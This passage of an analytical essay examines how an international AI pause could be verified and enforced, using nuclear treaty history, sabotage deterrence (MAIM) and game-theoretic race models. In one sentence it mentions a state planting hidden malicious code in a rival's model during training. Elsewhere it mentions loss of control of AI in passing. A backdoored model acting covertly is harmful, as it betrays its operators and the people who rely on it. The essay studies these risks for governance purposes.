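Coe and Vaynman also prove that without this trade-off a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. If inspectors could see everything, the other side would know of a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. In an AI pause, a country would also need to be able to restart its own programme without delay.

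### The evidence for the trade-off

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could provide enough evidence of compliance without inspections. A factory for civilian planes, however, could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked such factories, but Britain did not want them to see what one British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few military supplies it had left. Britain feared that France would stop trusting its promise of protection if the shortage became known.

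Talks about freezing the superpowers' missile forces failed in 1964. Better satellites then let each side count the other's missile silos, and an agreement followed in 1972. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, so that treaty needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but later realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final arrangement included a sensor at the exit of a Soviet missile factory. It showed whether a missile leaving the factory was banned, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

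After 1991 the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, but it was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The buildings that inspectors most needed to see included his palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq therefore obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

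The earlier failure to detect Iraq's programme made this mistake more likely. According to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence relied mostly on presumption, because Iraq hid things so well that a lack of evidence seemed normal. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival has a hidden programme, and that inspectors would miss such a programme nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, its estimate should fall only to 57 per cent. A state that has hidden violations well in the past may therefore be unable to prove later that it has stopped.

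Cabinet papers, recordings and memoirs support the claim that leaders worried about what inspectors might learn. It is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome, because officials who opposed a deal for other reasons could also cite the risk of spying. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s after concluding that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Their opinion of the risk had changed more than the risk itself, so it is difficult to separate political will from the severity of the trade-off.

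### When looking transfers the capability

The trade-off could be worse for AI than for most weapons. A missile inspector may learn something useful but cannot take the missile away. An AI model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips. If inspectors had to handle the weights to check what a laboratory had built, they could copy the model for their government. In the example above, z would then be close to 1, and no agreement would be safe.

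Algorithmic secrets are even easier to carry away, because an inspector may be able to remember the main idea. Soviet spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied it. But the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A leading AI power already has data centres and could start using a stolen method much sooner. If the agreement fails, the inspected country also cannot take the knowledge back.

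The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to check. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear agreements. A ban on producing bomb material requires inspecting a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning that material into weapons might require inspecting many military bases. Counting AI chips and measuring electricity use is more like inspecting the plants, while checking that nobody is working on better algorithms is more like inspecting the bases, because inspectors would have to read research that was supposed to stay secret.

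Nuclear inspections can verify one fact without revealing others. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that concealed their design. The hash checks proposed for AI follow the same principle.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral organisation could also help by reporting only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret, and the infiltration of the Iraq inspections makes that trust harder to build. The trade-off between inspection and secrecy matters less if rivals can already steal most of a laboratory's secrets, as AI Frontiers argues they can. It would matter more if laboratories improved their security, because inspections would then expose secrets that spies could no longer reach.

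### What carries over from nuclear verification

Baker draws a cautiously optimistic conclusion from the nuclear record. The strongest verification system for each of the three main kinds of treaty (bans on acquiring weapons, limits on existing arsenals and bans on tests) has had no known major failure. The major failures occurred under earlier, weaker systems. After the discoveries in Iraq, for example, the IAEA negotiated stronger agreements that let its inspectors investigate suspected secret sites, and more than half of the countries concerned have accepted them.

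The most useful standard to carry over is timely warning, which means detecting a violation before the weapon is finished. To do this, the IAEA visits most declared material every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. An AI agreement could likewise base the frequency of its checks on the shortest time in which a secret build could become decisive.

Nuclear verification also combines several sources, including material accounts, inspections, cameras, satellites and spies. The IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. Combining sources helps most if they fail for different reasons. If three independent sources each have a 30 per cent chance of detecting a project, the chance that at least one detects it is 66 per cent. If all three share a blind spot, as the agencies and experts did with Iraq's magnets, the chance may remain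 close to 30 per cent.

Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system that governments can extend later, because every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, then all declared facilities, and then undeclared ones too. This took decades, and the largest step followed a near-disaster. Governments may not have that long to learn during an AI race.

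Other parts of nuclear verification do not transfer easily to AI. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025) that inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but cannot examine a chip and tell what it has computed. Baker adds that AI has no equivalent of the particles that enrichment releases. The table compares nuclear and AI verification.

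| | Nuclear material | AI computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical traces** | Inspectors can find stray particles by wiping surfaces with a cloth | Power use may reveal training while it runs, but little remains afterwards |
| **Permitted and banned uses** | Weapons need more highly enriched uranium than most power stations | The same chips can serve customers or train a banned model |
| **Time to a weapon** | Inspectors can estimate it from the material and equipment | Nobody can reliably predict when a project will reach a given capability |
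| **Supply of key inputs** | Mines and nuclear plants in many countries | A few companies make the most advanced chips |

Only the last row favours AI. The third row weakens the standard of timely warning, because nobody can set a reliable timetable for inspections without knowing how fast a secret build could finish. Continuous monitoring would need no timetable, but the inspected country would have to accept more access. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse instead propose attaching security devices to the chips to block banned computations, so that prevention would not depend on an inspector arriving in time.

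### What a handful of cases can establish

Governments have hidden illegal programmes with thousands of staff for more than a decade, and have also raced or gone to war over programmes that had stalled or stopped. These cases cannot show how often either happens, because violations that nobody discovered are missing from the record. The known cases may also be unusual, since the fullest evidence about Iraq came after its defeat and the Soviet admission followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. A stable government that cheated successfully might never have had to reveal it.

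Baker gives reasons to think few successful nuclear programmes remain unknown. States usually want others to know they have the bomb, because a secret weapon deters nobody, and new governments sometimes reveal what earlier ones hid. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a developer could gain by keeping its work secret until its lead was secure.

Successful detections are also few. Baker knows of only one country, Iran, that pursued nuclear weapons while under the IAEA's stronger inspections, and inspectors discovered undeclared activities there. One detection in one attempt is statistically consistent with any detection chance above about 5 per cent. All six North Korean nuclear tests were detected, but that record is still consistent with a chance as low as 61 per cent, and North Korea announced those tests instead of trying to hide them.

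States' choices about which treaties to sign also distort the record. If Coe and Vaynman are right, states mostly sign agreements that they can verify without exposing much. The good record of those treaties is then weak evidence of how well verification would work in harder cases, such as a ban on algorithm research, because governments that faced comparable problems usually signed nothing.

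## What can the others do once they find a secret build?

The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for about two years after the United States and Britain confronted Moscow about it in 1990. Detecting cheating achieves little without an effective response. A country planning a secret AI build would consider what its rivals could do if they caught it, whether they could do it in time, and whether they would still want to.

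### Restarting development

The mildest response is for a country to resume its own programme. As in Gan's model, the threat to do so is credible unless an open race is so dangerous that the country would rather be overtaken. The country also needs chips and staff it can quickly put back to work, and enough time to catch up before the secret build becomes decisive.

Companies can restart too, but have few other options. They cannot impose sanctions or lawfully sabotage a competitor, but they can sue it or complain to a regulator if it has broken a law or a contract. The legally binding disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would help, because a court could punish a false one. Lawsuits can take years, so a regulator with the power to halt a project during an investigation would be more useful.

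Companies in the same country have one advantage over rival states because their government can still punish a cheater after the race is over. The threat fails only if the winning company's AI makes the company too powerful for the government to control.

### Penalties and lost supplies

Governments can also fine companies, close their markets to a rival country's products or cut off its chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that powerful states could halt supplies of the most advanced AI chips for months or even years, because the supply chains are easily disrupted. Threats of such penalties are fairly easy to believe, because the government imposing them would lose some trade but far less than it would lose in a war, and it could lift them if the rival lets inspectors in.

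However, chips the rival has already installed keep working. Suppose, as Gan does, that a growing stock of chips doubles research speed every year. If the stock stopped growing and nothing else changed, a secret build would take longer to finish, as the table shows.

| Time to finish if new chips keep arriving | Time to finish if they stop |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 months |
| 12 months | 17 months |
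| 36 months | About 10 years |

Cutting off chips could therefore cripple a slow project that relied on future supplies, but would add only about a week to a project three months from completion. It would also do less harm to a country that made its own chips.

Fines and trade sanctions take time to work too, and a country that has completed a decisive system may be able to ignore them. IAPS similarly argues that international pressure could no longer make a country with a decisive advantage keep its promises. Economic penalties work best against a build that would give its owner only a temporary lead.

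### What an alarm proves

A government usually has to respond before it is certain. Suppose that 5 per cent of rivals cheat, and that monitoring raises an alarm for 80 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest rivals. Among 2,000 rivals, it would raise alarms for 80 of the 100 cheats and 95 of the 1,900 honest rivals, so more than half of the alarms would be false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
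|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 175 | 1,825 | 2,000 |

Only 80 of the 175 alarms are correct, or about 46 per cent. Most are false even though the monitoring is fairly accurate, because honest rivals are much more common than cheats.

With the numbers in the running example, that isn't enough to justify even a restart. If the government restarts openly, its rival will race too, whether or not it was cheating, and each will get a payoff of 1.0. If the government keeps pacing, it gets 0.6 if the rival is cheating and 2.5 if it is honest, or about 1.63 on average. The government should restart only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that the rival is cheating.

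A second, independent alarm with the same error rates would raise the probability that someone is cheating to 93 per cent. Two such checks would both catch a cheat 64 per cent of the time, which is twice the 32 per cent needed for deterrence in Gan's game. But the second check takes up some of the time available to respond, and it adds little if the same misleading evidence caused both alarms.

Successful deterrence also makes alarms less believable. If only 1 per cent of rivals cheated, a rival that set off one alarm would be cheating about 14 per cent of the time, and a rival that set off two would be cheating about 72 per cent of the time. A government that trusted its rival would then ignore even two alarms.

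Harsher punishment can only partly make up for weak detection, because false alarms punish honest countries too. Suppose every alarm leads to a penalty. A penalty of about 0.93 would be enough to cancel the gain from a secret build, and an honest country would lose only about 0.05 on average to false alarms. If the response were a devastating attack, equivalent to a penalty of 30, an honest country would lose 1.5 on average. That is everything it gains from the agreement, so it would have no reason to sign.

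Governments would also hesitate to carry out such a threat. If attacking an honest rival is ten times as bad as failing to stop a real build, a government needs to be about 91 per cent sure that the build is real before it attacks. A cheat can then avoid the harshest punishment by keeping the evidence ambiguous.

The best first response to an alarm is therefore one that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as demanding an inspection. Refusing the inspection would be further evidence of cheating but, as the case of Iraq showed, not proof.

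### The case for threatening sabotage

Sabotage is attractive because it might stop the build without restarting the race. If it worked and the two countries returned to pacing, the responder would get nearly 2.5, compared with 1.0 if it restarted its own programme. The builder would also do better than in a restarted race. It would be left with 1.9 after the extra 0.6 deducted for racing in Gan's numbers. The threat of sabotage would therefore deter a secret build only if the chance of finding and stopping it was at least 54 per cent.

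The main proposal for using this threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They argue that a state racing towards a "strategic monopoly" threatens its rivals' survival, because it can dominate them if it keeps control of a superintelligence and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. They therefore expect its rivals to "act to disable threatening AI projects" instead of waiting.

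A state could begin by covertly interfering with a rival's training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this threat of attack as the default situation between great powers, even without a treaty. To make the situation more stable, they want states to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, explain how they would escalate and open their own projects to inspection. They also want states to avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals could no longer threaten them.

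The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, which they cite as a precedent for preventive attack. It decided against a strike, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics therefore ask too much of MAIM. It does not require weapons that could survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would not know who sabotaged its project.

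### Would the threat work?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI work. A state might put a data centre underground or spread training across many sites. Even if it built in the open, outsiders might not be able to tell how dangerous its AI was. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it could detect only with those inspections.

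Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and hot to move underground easily, and that most laboratories have poor security. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their reply works for today's largest projects, but not for small hidden sites or research that needs few chips.

Critics also doubt that states could agree on a red line, a threshold that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. MIRI points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, even if nobody intended this. States might have only days or weeks to respond once recursion was unmistakable.

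In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still seem unwilling to test the threshold.

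Vague threats may deter a state that wants to avoid trouble, but they are less useful against one that expects to finish before anyone is sure what it is doing. If Davidson is right that a breakout on declared chips might take a week, a government would have to decide in advance what evidence would justify an attack.

Sabotage may also not do enough damage. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects down.

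RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr add that sabotage may leave a builder no worse off than obeying would. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try to build. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The RAND argument also seems too strong when the alternative is mutual pacing, because a builder that gets caught has wasted its effort. But that penalty is small, so sabotage has to succeed often to deter secret builds.

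Sabotage might work better by creating doubt than by destroying anything. IAPS suggests that a rival could insert hidden malicious code into a model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The owner might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes.

### From sabotage to force

Leaders might not dare to carry out the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that past sabotage mostly happened in wartime, and that governments may be too slow to develop the methods they would need. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

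Force is even less credible between nuclear powers. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues warn that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which would make it easy to start a war by mistake.

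Force would be easier to use against a weaker state. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The great powers could perhaps enforce such a ban on other states, but enforcing it on one another would be much harder.

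If a government discovers a nearly finished project and threatens to bomb it, the builder might also rush to deploy an unsafe system, which is the outcome the government feared. Tan and an article from the Lowy Institute describe the same danger in any winner-takes-all race.

Supporters expect the ladder of attacks to reduce these dangers. A small cyberattack could show that a state was serious and leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. This seems plausible for a slow build, but a fast one might be finished before the threats became serious enough to stop it.

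IAPS estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, IAPS estimates a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, it estimates a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its supporters expect. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the steps are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

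The critics disagree about what to do instead. MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in data centres to train frontier models. Rivals could see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond, but the world would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they disperse and protect their own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour a more resilient AI industry. Both proposals would reduce the danger of war but would also make it harder to stop a secret build by sabotage. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single step would let one country dominate.

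### When suspicion is enough for war

The most serious problem with threatening force is that it may be used against a country that has done nothing wrong. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that can arm itself and a rival that can attack first to prevent this. If the rival can always see whether the state is arming, there is peace, because the state knows that arming would lead to an attack. If the state can arm in secret, it may hope to finish before the rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

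They also find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. To see why with the running numbers, suppose one country has no evidence about whether the other is building, but could launch an attack that would certainly stop any build. Without an attack, it gets 2.5 if the other country is pacing and 0.6 if the other is building. If attacking would leave it with 1.0 after the losses from war, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of a secret build is above 79 per cent. If better weapons raised the 1.0 to 2.0, that threshold would fall to 26 per cent.

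| What the attacker gets after an attack | Chance of a secret build that justifies attacking | Share of attacks that hit a country that was pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 79% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 74% |

The last column assumes that, as in the inspection game, each country randomizes its choice so that the other is indifferent between its options. When a country loses less by attacking, it is willing to attack on less suspicion, which makes secret building rarer but means a larger share of attacks hit innocent countries. This is an argument against relying on better methods of sabotage or attack without also improving detection.

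War may be less likely than such models suggest. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and this uncertainty makes them less likely to fight, so models that leave it out predict too many wars. A government that doubted whether a rival's AI project would ever be decisive might likewise prefer to wait. It would have less reason to wait if it thought it was about to lose its last chance to act.

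Countries could avoid attacks based on mistaken suspicion by showing one another what they were doing, but secrecy can be in their interest. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that begin with no secrets, invest in their armed forces and then bargain, and that fight if the bargaining fails. The states choose to keep each other guessing about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

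Certainty about a state's strength might not last. If a rival were sure that the state was strong and offered it good terms, the state could save money by quietly arming less. The rival would then have reason to doubt the state's strength and demand more. AI developers may have a similar reason to leave rivals unsure of their progress, even if they are keeping an agreement. A country that is behind may want to appear dangerous, and one that is ahead may want to avoid provoking an attack.

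Root combines several of these problems. He first shows that the United States and China would sabotage each other in a single encounter. He then adds, in turn, powerful "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated encounters, and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, but it can make it harder if success today brings a lasting advantage, as in McBride and Skaperdas's model of conflict.

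Conditions for cooperation can emerge only when Root adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control. Both countries then have something to lose from continuing the contest, whoever is ahead. But fear of these risks can also justify an attack if one country keeps building. A government that expects a rival to lose control of its AI has reason to sabotage the project even if it does not fear domination, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even the rival's allies would be alarmed.

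## Do racers behave better when they can see one another?

A government that could see into its rival's laboratories would be less likely to attack an innocent country by mistake. But it would also learn how strong the rival was, and that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed how this could happen in an early formal model of an AI race.

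### Why knowing a rival's strength can add danger

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

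A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners, because giving up safety can add at most 1 to a team's score in the race.

Armstrong and his co-authors compare three cases. The teams may know nobody's capability, not even their own, or they may know only their own, or they may know everyone's. For two teams with an e of 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

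| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% | 23% |

When both capabilities are known, the danger depends on how close the teams are. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.5. The leader can rule this out only by lowering its safety to 0.3, because the other team then cannot get ahead even with no precautions. The leader wins, but its low safety level leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

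A team that knows only its own capability cannot tell whether a rival is close behind, so a strong team expects to win even if it is careful. Weak teams take large risks, but a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too. As µ rises, the probability that both teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ², while the probability of a close race falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

Teams that know nothing have to choose one level of safety for every situation. Once µ reaches 2, cutting corners no longer improves a team's chance of winning by enough to justify the risk. Armstrong and colleagues defend the odd-sounding assumption that teams know nothing by saying that AI researchers know their own resources but not how hard AI is to build. That was easier to believe in 2013 than it is now that companies constantly measure their models' progress.

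Openness can also help in this model if the teams are less hostile. With an e of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that would benefit from its rival's success has less reason to take risks to overtake it, so the leader can be more careful.

### When luck also matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, a state's chance of winning is

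1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning, and a state that gives up all its safety against an equal, fully careful rival raises its chance from 50 to 73 per cent. If m is 6, the same small lead gives 65 per cent, and giving up all safety makes victory almost certain.

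More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states gain more by cutting corners. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety to win if they find they are close. In one of the paper's examples, openness is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above 6. At lower values, even closely matched states have little to gain from cutting safety, so the calming effect of seeing a wide gap outweighs the danger of seeing a narrow one.

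This result is uncomfortable for anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of a few months would decide everything. Such a race is highly decisive, which is when learning that a rival is close behind is most dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. But the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, sped up the race by showing the United States how far the Soviet programme had come. The United States then gave its own delayed satellite programme priority and launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.

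These cases illustrate the model rather than test it, and the missile case fits it awkwardly. In the model, a state that knows it is far behind tends to compete less, but the United States raced even though it believed it was far behind. The paper attributes this to Soviet leaders boasting about their missiles without proving that they had them.

### Strength and honesty are different secrets

Both models are about seeing a rival's capability. The players choose their level of safety once, and they have made no agreement that anyone could break. The models therefore give no reason to think that checking whether a rival keeps its promises is dangerous. In the repeated games discussed earlier, by contrast, the outcome depends on whether players can see each other's moves, and a country's capability does not show whether it is keeping an agreement.

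Adding a promise to the two-team race shows how differently the two kinds of information can work. This illustration is not from either paper. Let µ be 2 and e be 1, and suppose both teams promise complete safety before they know their capabilities. Each then has an even chance of building an AI that works, so the race is worth 0.5 to each. Without the promise, a race in which they know both capabilities would be worth only 0.29 to each, so both gain by promising.

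Now suppose they learn that one team is ahead by 0.3. If the other team keeps its promise, it will lose, and it gains nothing if its rival succeeds. By secretly cutting its safety to just below 0.7, it could win and have a nearly 70 per cent chance of an AI that works. Learning who is ahead therefore tempts the trailing team to cheat, and only a check on whether it keeps its promise could deter it.

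Ideally, therefore, an agreement would show whether each party had kept to its limits without showing which was ahead. Outside evaluators could come close to this by keeping a model's test results private and confirming only that the company had done its safety work. A limit on the pace of progress is harder to check without revealing who is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, for example, a firm detects its rival's cheating from how capable the rival's models are.

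Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret can also interfere with building trust, and so make an agreement harder to reach. The race models do not include this effect.

### Copying a rival in long and short races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race in which players do respond to each other's moves. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which a simulated population of players tries out strategies and tends to imitate those that earn more. This method does not assume that players work out the best strategy.

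The race is W steps long. In each round, a player who develops safely pays 1 and moves forward one step, while a player who develops unsafely pays nothing and moves one and a half steps. The two players share a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins 10,000. A player who always develops unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The risk is proportionally lower for a player who develops unsafely only some of the time.

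Players follow one of three strategies. Some always develop safely, some never do, and reciprocators start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

If the goal is near, say 100 steps away, the prize is worth 100 per step and the benefit in each round hardly matters. A reciprocator that meets an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round. It retaliates by developing unsafely from then on, but both now move at the same speed, so it never catches up and the rival still wins.

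All players would do better with safe development if p is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent. But imitation favours safe strategies only if p is above 1 − 1/4.5, or 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, most players end up developing unsafely, though safety would be better for everyone. Reciprocating does not lower either threshold compared with always developing safely.

If the goal is a million steps away, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so losing half a step no longer matters and players care mainly about what they earn in each round. Before setbacks, two safe players earn 1 each per round and two unsafe players earn 2 each, so mutual safety is better if p is above 50 per cent.

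A player who is always safe gets 0.6 per round against an unsafe rival, which gets 2.4. With these payoffs and no outside monitoring, imitation favours unconditional safety only if p is above 64 per cent. A reciprocator earns less than its rival for one round and then matches it, so imitation favours reciprocity whenever p is above 50 per cent. In a long race, reciprocity therefore sustains safe play whenever safety is better for both players.

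Han and colleagues also model a chance that unsafe developers are caught and lose their earnings for that round. When this chance is small, reciprocators do better against unsafe developers than always-safe developers do. When it is large, always-safe developers do better, probably because reciprocators that copy an unsafe rival get caught too.

However, this does not mean that reciprocity can survive secret building. The chance of being found out works like a regulator's fine, and reciprocators always see their rival's last move, whether or not the rival is found out. A reciprocator that saw nothing would keep developing safely, so the threshold would rise from 50 back to 64 per cent. For risks between those two figures, safe development in the long race depends on players seeing each other's moves.

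The paper also recommends encouraging risk-taking where p is low, because faster progress then benefits everyone. This holds in the model whether a setback harms one racer or several, but the calculation leaves out harm to people outside the race.

### What participants did in an AI race

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, described earlier, people played a short version of this game with the same payoffs per round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online.

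With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, two players who always chose the unsafe option could expect about 27 points each, compared with 59 for two who always chose the safe one. Participants in that group still chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time after the first round. The rate was the same when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, and 64 per cent when it was 10 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's willingness to gamble in a separate task would affect how often they chose the unsafe option. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results.

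The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rivals. In the main analysis, if a player had just chosen the safe option, seeing the rival choose the unsafe one raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 90 per cent. That would turn a 50 per cent chance into 65 per cent. But two players may appear to copy each other when both were reckless from the start. A second analysis, which allows for such differences between pairs, found that the odds rose by 33 per cent, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. This smaller increase could be due to chance.

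The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34 per cent in one version of the analysis. In another version, the increase was 27 per cent and not statistically significant. Players who had just chosen the unsafe option were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

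Theory also predicts that some laggards will not rush. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile holds back a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model, a wider gap increases the danger when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low.

The experiment cannot show whether visibility makes people behave better, because all players saw both sides' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk after each round. Testing this would require a comparison group that could not see its rivals' choices. If people do copy what they see, visibility could spread recklessness as easily as restraint, and later behavior would depend heavily on how the race begins. Participants who chose the unsafe option in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose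 it later.

### Cooperation when the evidence is unreliable

Economists have run closer tests of imperfect monitoring, though these don't mention AI. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, there was a 7 in 8 chance of another. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the other player gained between 3 and 8. In most groups, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players saw their partner's final move but not the intended one, so an apparent betrayal might be an accident.

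The table shows how people behaved in the last four games of each session. The final column gives the share of players who kept cooperating immediately after their partner's first defection.

| Benefit to partner ÷ cost | Moves reversed | Cooperation, all rounds | Forgave first defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 8 | 32% | 17% or 29% |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% |
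| 4 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% |
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% |

The paper gives two different figures for forgiveness in the first row. That row is the only one in which no equilibrium supports cooperation, and people cooperated much less there. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, people cooperated about as much with one move in 16 reversed as with no errors, but clearly less with one in eight reversed.

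Noise also changed people's strategies. Most punished the first defection when there were no errors, but many waited for a second or third when there were. One common strategy was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. Many participants said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. When the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost, tit-for-two-tats earned about 30 points per game on average, compared with 21 for always defecting. Even so, nearly a quarter of the players in that group seem to have defected all the time.

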